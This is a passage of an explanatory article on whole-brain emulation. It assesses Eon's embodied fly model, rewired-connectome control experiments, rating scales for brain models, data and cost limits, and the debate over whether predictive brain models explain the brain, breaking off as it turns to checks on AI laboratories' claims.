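Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is accurate, and there would have been little to dispute if Eon had used that term in March.

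Little had changed by September, when Janelia's map of a male fly set off the craze for connecting flies to video games. That map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware, and includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers can now begin to use real wiring where Eon had to use controllers. Mineault looked for the source code behind the popular demonstrations and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced so much of the behaviour that the wiring was irrelevant. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

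### A mouse within two years

According to The Decoder, Eon said in March 2026 that it next planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. That is 500 times as many neurons as the fly has. The deadline of about March 2028 has not yet passed.

Computing power is unlikely to stop it, since IBM ran 55 million point neurons in 2007. Mapping is the harder part, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that mapping the fly brain took hundreds of scientists six years and that researchers expect the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Better tracing software could shorten that considerably, but Eon would need the map in far less than 10 years. Andregg considers scanning a known engineering problem that depends on funding, and has said that the biggest uncertainty for the human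 brain is how to model the neurons.

Eon could also meet the deadline in a weaker sense by using statistical rules to fill in the missing wiring, as the human-scale projects did. The company has not said whether that would count, or what a mouse emulation would have to do to qualify.

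## Experiments that test what the wiring contributes

Experimenters can find out which part of an embodied model produces its behaviour by changing only one part and checking whether the behaviour changes. For a connectome, they usually compare the original network with a rewired control, a copy in which each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets random new partners. If the copy behaves like the original, the behaviour doesn't depend on which neuron connects to which. Researchers can also test a model's predictions in living animals.

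### Predictions tested in living flies

Shiu and colleagues used both methods in 2024 on a brain model that had no body. They made a chosen set of neurons fire artificially, such as those that taste sugar, usually at 10 to 200 spikes a second, and recorded which other neurons fired, above all the proboscis motor neuron MN9. They also silenced neurons one at a time in the model to predict which ones feeding requires. They checked many of these predictions in living flies, using light to switch cell types on or off.

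The model's score of 91 percent on 164 predictions combines easy tests with hard ones. One of the hard ones concerned Ir94e neurons, a group of taste neurons that earlier research had linked to an attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, an effect nobody had measured, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. It also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would stop the response even to strong sugar. Both predictions held in real flies. When the team switched on the Ir94e neurons, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water, but many still responded to a solution twenty times stronger. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

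A test on grooming showed that a simulation can correctly predict activity that synapse counts alone would not. Two groups of touch neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies matched the prediction, although the synapse counts suggest that both groups would activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but the team had not yet tested that explanation in an animal.

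The wrong predictions also suggested what the model was missing. Activating a cell type named Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so in a fly, activating it probably lifts inhibition on the feeding circuit. The model's neurons start out silent, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When the team disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

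Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar neurons firing 100 times a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. This comparison favours the real network because the team had tuned the model's one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, so that this same stimulus would drive MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They did not retune it for the shuffled versions.

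The other predictions don't depend much on that choice. Raising or lowering the parameter by 30 percent left the accuracy at 88 or 85 percent. The team's assumption that glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, is inhibitory throughout the brain matters more. If glutamate is excitatory instead, the model no longer predicts that bitter and Ir94e neurons suppress feeding.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

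In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd model that connected a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. According to The Transmitter, they had begun in December 2025 and rushed to finish after Eon announced its fly. They connected 148 sensors on the fly's legs and body at random to the 82 sensory neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's 302-neuron network ran with fixed connection strengths. A decoder, which was an artificial neural network, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. Deep reinforcement learning adjusted the decoder until the legs moved like those of filmed flies.

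The hybrid walked realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues called the result "biologically meaningless" and said it offers no insight into either animal.

The sphinx shows, by counterexample, that realistic movement is not sufficient evidence of a realistic brain model, at least when a trained component sits between brain and body. It doesn't show that every model joining a connectome to a body is uninformative, and it didn't directly test Eon's fly, whose brain and body were connected differently.

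*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 together with its reviews. The editors judged the work valuable and its evidence solid. Brunton and colleagues had written that a randomly connected network could work as well as the worm's, because all the learning happens in the decoder. The first reviewer pointed out that they had not tried one, and suggested replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system. The omission is awkward in a paper about careless interpretation, and without that comparison nobody can say whether the worm's wiring helped.

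Two reviewers also doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as it looked. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their circuits may supply a real rhythm that the decoder turns into another animal's steps. Brunton and colleagues instead attribute the rhythm in their simulated worm neurons to the moving legs, because sensors detect the stepping and the neurons follow it. Feeding the worm network a constant signal would help decide between these explanations.

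The third reviewer asked how the team could have known that the sphinx model was useless if it had contained a fly's brain, since the walking alone wouldn't have revealed it. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on a different model in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They trained a controller built around the fly's connectome and gave a rewired copy the same training. In the hardest walking test, a fast turn, the average angle error was 8.3 degrees with the real wiring and 13.6 degrees with the rewired copy. An ordinary neural network with no biological wiring had an error of 13.9 degrees.

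The real wiring was better, but the rewired controller also learned to walk. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that led to wrong taste predictions in the untrained model. Their controller still worked, which suggests that training can compensate for doubtful biological assumptions.

### Fifteen pathways with criteria set in advance

One way to stop training from hiding a model's faults is not to train it. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, took a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and gave every cell the neuron equation and parameters that Shiu and colleagues had published. The network had 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. (About 6,400 of the "neurons" were really glia and other cells, which hardly affected the results.)

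Before adding a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose roles in behaviour biologists already knew. In each test they stimulated the neurons at one end of a pathway and recorded the target at the other. They had written down the measurements and thresholds beforehand. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose most of that effect in a rewired network, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour.

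| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed: 7 | Sugar activating MN9; bitter suppressing that response; LPLC2 visual neurons driving the escape neuron, alone and together with LC4; steering by DNa02; steering by PFL3; front-leg grooming by DNg12 |
| Conditional: 4 | The escape neuron driving the jump muscle's motor neuron; steering by DNa01; walking by DNp09; backward walking by MDN |
| Failed: 4 | Sugar on the legs activating MN9; LC4 alone at the standard stimulus; retreat by LC16; courtship pursuit by LC10a |

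Minnick and colleagues found that, in tests ending on a single identified neuron, a pathway worked at some strength of stimulation if it supplied about 2 percent or more of that neuron's incoming synapses. LPLC2, which detects approaching objects, supplies 6.5 percent of the escape neuron's input and drove it at 45 spikes a second. In the rewired network, the escape neuron stayed silent. The next link in the escape route failed because the escape neuron provides only 0.5 percent of the jump motor neuron's chemical synapses. In a living fly, the two cells are also joined by an electrical synapse, a direct channel between them that the connectome doesn't record. Adding a substitute by hand restored the link.

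Some of the seven passes are more convincing than others. MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times. Giving every neuron a small amount of background activity pushed the sugar response below its threshold. The bitter result is more persuasive than its size suggests, because the team had predicted in writing that this test would fail.

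The two steering passes, DNa02 and PFL3, have a more serious problem. The criterion was stronger activity in the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side. In the simulated body, stronger activity produces larger steps on that side, which turn the fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Both pathways therefore met the criterion while implying a turn in the wrong direction. A reader who cares about the behaviour could reasonably count five passes instead of seven.

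Minnick and colleagues report this themselves and offer a plausible cause. In a walking fly, DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, but a silent network has no leg activity for it to reduce. Shiu's model missed Phantom for the same reason. With background activity of 2 spikes a second, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but the effect on the left fell short of the team's threshold by 0.004 spikes a second.

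### What carried the fly to the odour

The team then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, the body that Eon had used. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls. They reached 95 percent of the sources with the real wiring and 18 percent with rewired networks.

To check whether the flies were using their senses, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from each run and replayed them from a starting direction rotated by 30 degrees. Flies running the replayed commands reached 2 percent of the sources. Flies that started in the same rotated direction with their senses working reached 94 percent, so the success didn't come from a fixed path that happened to suit the arena.

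The comparison with the rewired network is harder to interpret, because two hand-written rules connect the brain to the body. One concerns the gait. The body's own controller produces the steps, and the leg motor neurons determine only how large they are. The other rule steers. It slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger by multiplying the size of their steps by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

Here e is a steering signal between −1 and 1 that the program calculates from the odour on each side of the head, without using the network. A difference of 0.2 percent between the two sides is enough to give |e| a value of about 0.76. The network supplies v, the valence, which is the number of spikes from neurons that promote approach, minus the number from neurons that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. These neurons carry the output of the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning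 about odours.

The average valence was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired copies. For the same 0.2 percent difference in odour, the formula gives

- real wiring: 1 − 0.8 × 0.76 × 1.41 ≈ 0.14, which the program raises to its minimum of 0.3
- rewired network: 1 − 0.8 × 0.76 × 0.11 ≈ 0.93

The real network cuts the steps on one side by 70 percent, while the rewired network cuts them by 7 percent. The rewired fly has the same information about where the odour is but hardly turns towards it.

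Minnick and colleagues also tested what the wiring contributes. In an arena with three sources, they fixed the valence at 1.44 regardless of the network's activity. Rewired flies then reached an average of 2.55 sources instead of 0.10, and flies with no mushroom body reached all three. The team acknowledged that its experiments had not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

A month later, Muñoz Arias (*The cyborg fly*, 2026) rebuilt the loop from the published description and repeated the test in all nine arenas. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

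| Condition | Original study | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Rewired network | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, odour rule switched off | – | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
| Rewired network, valence fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

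The rebuilt fly reached 71 percent of the sources, which was not within 15 percentage points of the original score, the standard Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy. He had to choose details that the paper left open, such as the exact layout of the arenas. But the first four conditions ranked in the same order as in the original. In the new conditions, the real wiring did no better than a random walk when the odour rule was removed, and the wiring made almost no difference when the valence was fixed.

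Signals from the smell neurons had to cross several layers of real connections to keep the valence high, and shuffling those connections broke the path. But one constant in the program could replace everything the wiring contributed. Minnick and colleagues write in their abstract that navigation "needs the measured wiring". That is true of their own loop, but a reader could easily think it means the navigation came from the connectome.

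### Learning after one class of synapse was rescaled

The same study also tested learning. While a fly searched for an odour, the program switched on a punishment signal that weakened some of the synapses leaving the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. After training, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of the 20 flies reached the source.

Flies that received the punishment signal without the odour avoided the source afterwards just as much as flies that received both, so pairing the two had not taught the flies to link them. The cause was runaway activity in the network as mapped, where 68 percent of the Kenyon cells responded to an odour and almost as many kept firing without one. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent respond to an odour.

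Minnick and colleagues corrected this by scaling one class of synapse in the antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing, to 0.15 of its original strength. In the adjusted network, none of the 20 simulated flies trained with the odour reached the source, but all 20 punished without the odour did. The correction has a biological basis, because in real flies these neurons excite their targets largely through electrical synapses. The team also set its rule for choosing the scale before trying any values. Even so, the learned association depends on the adjusted network, so the word "untrained" in the paper's title does not mean that the wiring produced it unaided.

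### When a rewired control is unfair

Before the navigation runs began, Minnick and colleagues also chose the constant that divides the valence so that the real network would score about 1.44, and they used the same constant for the rewired copies. Muñoz Arias instead calculated a separate constant for each network, using a male fly's connectome. The shuffled networks then reached 23.6 sources and the real wiring only 19.7. Using one constant for every network favors the real wiring, but calculating separate constants favors the shuffled networks because it amplifies a weak signal.

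Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, worked out how large this kind of bias can be. Suppose that a modeller tries many parameter settings, keeps those at which the real wiring performs well, and runs the shuffled networks at the same settings. The real wiring will tend to win even if neither wiring is better. If both sets of scores follow the same bell curve, its average false advantage is

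σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

where σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the modeller becomes more selective. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings makes λ about 0.8 and gives the real wiring a false lead of 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth raises the lead to 0.09.

Tuning each network separately removes this bias, but the tuned network may work only with properties no fly has. Liu therefore also limited the search to settings consistent with measurements from real flies, which reversed one result. In a model of the mushroom body, memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real connections from the Kenyon cells than with shuffled ones, even after separate tuning. Under the biological limits, it was 0.09 lower. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the real-wiring model couldn't learn at all, so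 the model itself is probably flawed.

Other results held in every version of the comparison. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate helped the model learn, and the fly's compass circuit needed its real layout to maintain a stable sense of direction.

A shuffled network can also outperform the real wiring because shuffling has given it a shortcut that the fly lacks. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026), simulated flies evolved to find food over 600 generations. Standard shuffling sent more than 10 percent of the smell neurons' output straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 percent in the real connectome. When Park added the same shortcut to the real wiring, its performance improved in all ten runs.

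Training makes the comparison even less certain. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, describe an earlier experiment in which a trained model of the compass circuit had to remember a direction. The real wiring beat 29 of 30 random networks, but only 24 of 30 when the random networks kept each neuron's number of connections. The second result, or a better one, would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict Liu's finding about the compass, because a trained network can hold a direction over a short test in a different way from the real circuit. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model of fly vision, where removing a biased starting point and a weak random control substantially changed the connectome's apparent advantage.

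### What the wiring does without stand-ins

Muñoz Arias shuffled the wiring in several ways to find out which of its features matter. He ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly, each with about 160,000 neurons, and labelled every artificial component he added. In both animals, sugar made the proboscis extend in five runs out of five. Shuffling connections across the whole nervous system silenced MN9, and shuffling only the number of synapses in each connection nearly silenced it. But when he swapped partners of the same cell type, MN9 kept firing, at 51 to 54 spikes a second in the male, compared with 51 for the real wiring. Feeding therefore depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, and much less on which individual cells connect.

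His female network also responded more strongly to sugar than the earlier study's network, with MN9 firing at about 20 spikes a second instead of 1.9. Both networks were based on the same fly and gave each synapse the same effect, but he used a version of the map with more synapses and made some corrections to the network. A pathway's response can therefore look weak or strong depending on how researchers process data from the same brain.

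The leg wiring produced a reflex. When Muñoz Arias pushed a joint, signals from the leg's sensors activated the motor neurons that resist the push. He then replaced the simulated muscles with motors, springs and other devices, and the reflex still occurred in 39 of 40 cases. The wiring could also steer the flies in flight. Stimulating the neuron DNa04 turned both flies towards the stimulated side, as long as a separately trained controller kept them in the air.

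Without such controllers, neither connectome could make the body stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in flight. The leg circuits produced a rhythm in a model that tracks average firing rates, but with spiking neurons, at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs produced one. Even when a rhythm appeared, it didn't coordinate the six legs. The models may need electrical synapses, chemicals that change how neurons respond, better estimates of synaptic strength, and a more realistic body.

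These results need some caution because most of the tests used only five shuffled networks of each kind. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still have the highest or lowest of the six scores one time in three. Muñoz Arias therefore gives more weight to results that hold across several tests and in both animals. He worked alone and an AI coding assistant wrote most of the code, but the simulator matched a standard program spike for spike. The two flies' networks also gave different results for several behaviours. For example, only the male network signalled a take-off when an object approached, possibly because part of the female's visual system is poorly labelled.

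Measurements in living worms show that wiring can be a poor guide to how neurons affect one another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate single neurons in 113 worms while recording the other neurons in the head. Of the 23,433 pairs they measured, only 6 percent met their strict standard for a functional connection, and many pairs joined directly by synapses showed no sign of one. A model based on the anatomy predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have.

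Randi and colleagues then fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their recordings, and the agreement was still poor. The agreement improved somewhat in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, so part of the mismatch comes from signals that travel outside the synapses, which better estimates of synaptic strength alone won't fix.

The worm and fly results are less contradictory than they seem. Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's anatomy predicted the strength of each neuron's response to each of the others, and it predicted this poorly. It was better for cruder predictions, since pairs with a large predicted response also tended to have a larger measured one. The successful fly tests also mostly involved a crude prediction, whether a neuron would fire at all, and they were limited to short routes from the senses to the muscles.

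For routes of that kind, a connectome, a guess at each neuron's transmitter and one simple equation have been enough to predict much of feeding and antennal grooming, the first stage of escape, and a leg reflex. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) points to a similar limit in fly larvae. The number and strength of connections account for the overall response, while the exact wiring matters for where particular inputs go. No team has yet shown that wiring alone can coordinate walking, keep a fly in the air or guide it to the source of a smell.

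## Rating brain models on a common scale

Experiments on flies and worms usually test one model at a time, on a few circuits whose function biologists already know. Comparing a fly model with a model of rat cortex requires a common measure, which Zanichelli and colleagues proposed in their 2025 survey. They rated published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, covering both the biology a model includes and what it can do. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the team's short summary, covers 12 landmark simulations and describes them as strong on connectivity but with limited validation of their behaviour.

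The table condenses the survey's definitions. The survey defines eleven dimensions but rates models on ten. Plasticity means that connections change with experience. Neuromodulation means that chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Level needed for a minimal emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Complex statistical rules or a partial connectome | Complete, verified connectome | 3 |
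| Share of neurons | Small circuit | One brain area, or several that interact | About the whole brain | About the whole body | 2 |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Some subtypes | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | 2 |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term | More extensive | Connections grow and disappear | – |
| Neuron detail | – | Artificial units without spikes | Point neurons | Multicompartment neurons | 2 |
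| Neuromodulation | None | One chemical system | Several | Several, with feedback | – |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Timescale of spikes | Microseconds | 2 |
| Behaviour | None | Simple responses | Simple feedback between neural systems | Complex behaviours | – |
| Personality | None | Basic traits | Scattered traits | Complete profile | – |
| Range of situations | No behaviour | Some familiar ones | All familiar ones | Unfamiliar ones too | – |
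| Learning | None | Over seconds | Over days | Over years | – |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), a revised web edition of the survey, gives the criteria for a minimal brain emulation in words, and the last column shows them translated into levels. A model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, represent a variety of cell types, use at least point neurons and run on the timescale of spikes. It doesn't have to learn, include dopamine or produce any behaviour. These criteria only determine whether a model is a candidate. The team treats faithfulness, or how well a model's predictions match the animal, as a separate measurement.

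The survey's leader, Schons, sets a higher bar in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion text for general readers. He reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models with multicompartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. He thinks no existing model should count as fully accurate. Within one team's publications, then, "emulation" can mean either a network of point neurons that never learns or a model far beyond any yet built.

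### Four models on four of the scales

The scores below come from an independent reading of the published definitions, not from the survey team. The survey came out six months before Eon's film, so it could not have covered that model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026) published the survey's data in *Data Repository*, so readers can compare the team's judgments with their own.

| Model | Connectivity | Share of neurons | Neuron detail | Behaviour |
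|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cat-scale run, 2009 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Spaun, 2012 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex, 2015 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first row refers to IBM's network of 1.6 billion neurons, which used measured wiring statistics. The faster network would get only a 1 for connectivity. The share of neurons is hard to score. By simple count it exceeds 100 percent, because a cat's whole brain has roughly 1.2 billion neurons, but IBM's network had no cerebellum, so a 1 is fairer. The web edition avoids this problem by defining a whole brain as at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

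Spaun gets a 0 for connectivity because its designers calculated the connections, although its division into brain areas might justify a 1. Its 3 for behaviour is generous, since a 3 requires complex behaviours that emerge from interacting systems, and Spaun's designers planned nearly all of its behaviour. Eon's fly gets a 1 for behaviour because its responses to sugar and dust are simple and its controllers supplied the movements.

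Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake, because the definitions don't make a step from 1 to 2 in one column worth the same as a step in another. IBM and Blue Brain would tie at 5, even though IBM scores higher on share of neurons and Blue Brain on neuron detail, the two qualities Modha and Markram had argued about.

Of the four, Eon's fly comes closest to a minimal emulation. It has a complete connectome, point neurons and a time step shorter than a spike. The published brain model has 127,400 neurons, 91 percent of a fly's 140,000, so it counts as a whole brain under the survey's original 90 percent threshold but not under the later 95 percent one. It falls short most clearly on the criterion for cell types, which Philip Shiu, who built the brain model, helped to write. The model rates level 1 because it gives every neuron the same equation and distinguishes only excitatory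 from inhibitory cells. On a strict reading, it fails the criterion, though a lenient reader could argue that cell types also differ in their wiring, which the model does include.

The scores depend on what modellers put into a model and how it behaved, but not on whether those inputs caused the behaviour. The digital sphinx, the worm connectome that walked in a fly's body, would get a 3 for both connectivity and share of neurons because it included every neuron in the worm. Its realistic walking would earn at least a 1 for behaviour. A deliberately meaningless model would therefore match or beat Eon's fly in three of the four columns. Blue Brain likewise gets the top score for neuron detail whether or not its ion-channel densities are right.

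### Recordings and wiring maps

According to the team's summary, the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Modellers need a connectome for the wiring and recordings from living animals to set the other parameters and test the model. The table combines Schons's recording figures with the survey's connectome figures.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Largest connectome |
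|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 50% | Complete, from several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1% | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0% | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The fly's map is complete, but it has few recordings. Researchers have good recordings from the fish and are still working on its map. The fly's 1 percent may be too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues also mention imaging tens of thousands of neurons in fish and flies. Researchers have very rarely obtained a map and recordings from the same animal, which matters because even genetically identical worms can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections.

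The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

Coverage also overstates how much a recording reveals. Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which a protein inside each neuron glows when the cell is active. They typically take 1 to 30 pictures a second. At 10 pictures a second, a neuron firing 50 times a second fires five times between pictures. Schons puts the ideal at more than 40 pictures a second for an hour. One of the larger worm datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, 1.7 times a second, for 16 minutes per animal.

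Recording from living brains will probably remain harder than imaging preserved ones. A laboratory can spend years photographing preserved tissue, but it has to record brain activity while the animal is alive, through tissue that scatters light. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if ever. The survey therefore recommends working out how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that knowledge to mammals.

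Mapping is limited mainly by cost. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. In mice it still costs more than $1,000 per neuron, so mapping a whole mouse brain would cost more than $70 billion. To map one for $1 billion, the team's benchmark budget, laboratories would have to cut the cost to about $14 per neuron.

More data do help some models. The survey describes an artificial neural network that Simeon and colleagues trained on recordings from 284 worms. It could predict the worms' neural activity 20 to 30 steps ahead, up to about 20 seconds. Its errors shrank steadily as the data grew. Extending the forecast to 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

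But more of the same data won't necessarily fix a model built from wiring, as Randi and colleagues found when they fitted one to their worm recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They want experimenters to switch individual neurons on and off while recording the rest, and to add molecular labels to connectomes. They also say nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so one thing the field lacks is knowledge of what to measure.

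### The raters' interests

Two of the survey's five authors, Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, build models of the kind it rates, and Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems. Schons owns the company that coordinated the project and administered its funds. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose Shiu's equity and Schons's company. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, is one of the 39 contributors they list.

The contributors also include Kenneth Hayworth and Srinivas Turaga, who both criticised Eon's claims the following year, so the list doesn't suggest that Eon controlled the survey. The overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field. Zanichelli and Arkhipov had already written *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) with colleagues including Patrick Mineault, a sceptic of the fly craze, and Andreas Tolias, who makes AI models of mouse vision.

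The scale's emphasis on connectomes and biological detail suits people who build models from them. The conclusion that the field needs more data also suits them, and it comes with a list of projects costing from $100,000 to more than $10 billion. That doesn't make either wrong, but researchers who build other kinds of model would probably have chosen different columns.

### Detail, prediction or explanation

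Simeon's worm network would score poorly on the survey's scale. It would get a 0 for connectivity because it has no real wiring, and a 1 for neuron detail because its units don't spike. The Beijing team's worm model, with 136 multicompartment neurons, would get a 3 for neuron detail. Yet a scientist who wants to predict what a worm's neurons will do in the next ten seconds might reasonably prefer Simeon's.

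Other researchers have built scales around that preference. *BrainWideBench*, a set of tests based on recordings from several brain regions, includes tasks that score models on how well they predict neural activity. Its makers hope researchers can use models that predict well to learn how neurons and regions influence one another, and then as stand-ins for real circuits.

The Transmitter reported in November 2026 that several teams were investing tens of millions of dollars in AI foundation models of the brain, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink had all released or begun building one that year. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes an earlier example, a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. Tolias and his colleagues trained it on brain activity recorded while mice watched action films, and it can predict how the neurons would respond to new images.

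On 11 November *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, whose team built the digital sphinx. They discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

Supporters of large predictive models borrow the "bitter lesson" from AI research, which holds that general methods with more computing and data tend to beat methods built on human insight. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* applies it to neuroscience and predicts that scaling up will "uncover the principles that underlie brain function". The case that scaling improves prediction is strong, because larger models and datasets have done so in many fields, but it doesn't follow that scaling will uncover those principles. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* also treats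 prediction as understanding in its subtitle, which describes a model that predicts human brain responses as "trained to understand" how the brain processes complex stimuli.

Serre and Pavlick argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) that successful prediction does not guarantee understanding. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick said in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026).

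The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts Hodgkin and Huxley's equations with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The equations predicted the shape of a spike with four variables and also explained it, because a reader can follow sodium rushing in and potassium flowing out more slowly. AlphaFold is extremely accurate but gives people no comparable explanation to reason with. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a similar doubt about brain models. Its author could use Newton's laws to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms, but a network with a huge number of parameters may have no such short description.

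This objection applies to emulations too. A perfect copy of a mouse brain would be as complicated as the original and no easier to understand, even if it scored 3 in every column. But researchers could stop it, change one synapse and run it again. They can do much the same with an AI model. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that AI models were not built to explain the brain but proposes experimenting on them as biologists do on flies. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* describes one attempt to look inside a network that predicts neural activity from video. An emulation would add some assurance that a change inside the model corresponds to a change inside the animal.

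The question about the body is harder to settle by inspecting a model. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain works, so models that leave it out will miss something. A network that predicts responses to films gets no feedback from movements of its own. But adding a body can also make a model harder to judge, because a trained link between the two can hide what the brain model is doing, as Brunton's sphinx showed.

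A more demanding test, using images for which models predict different responses, may narrow the gap between the two camps. Suppose one model represents a neuron as a detector of dogs' faces and another represents it as a detector of round shapes. Both may predict its responses to photographs of dogs, but only the second predicts a strong response to a clock. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, discusses the search for disagreements between models in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

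The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports differences between leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used each model to create images intended to control how strongly particular neurons fired, then showed the images to monkeys and recorded the neurons. A model can predict responses to ordinary images by using features that merely accompany the ones a neuron responds to, but relying on those features makes it less likely to control the neuron.

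Some advocates of emulation also propose using functional tests to guide which biological details a model needs (Linssen and Koene, 2025, *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*). Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call for standard tests that go beyond predicting activity and include behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances. Blue Brain's calcium experiment and the tests of the fly's brain model in living flies were both of this kind, but neither would raise the scores in the table.

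## How the same checks fare on AI laboratories' claims

The same five questions recur in disputes over brain simulations, and a reader can ask them about any AI laboratory's announcement.

1. What did the team count, and what did it call the result? IBM counted neurons and synapses and called the total "cat-scale".
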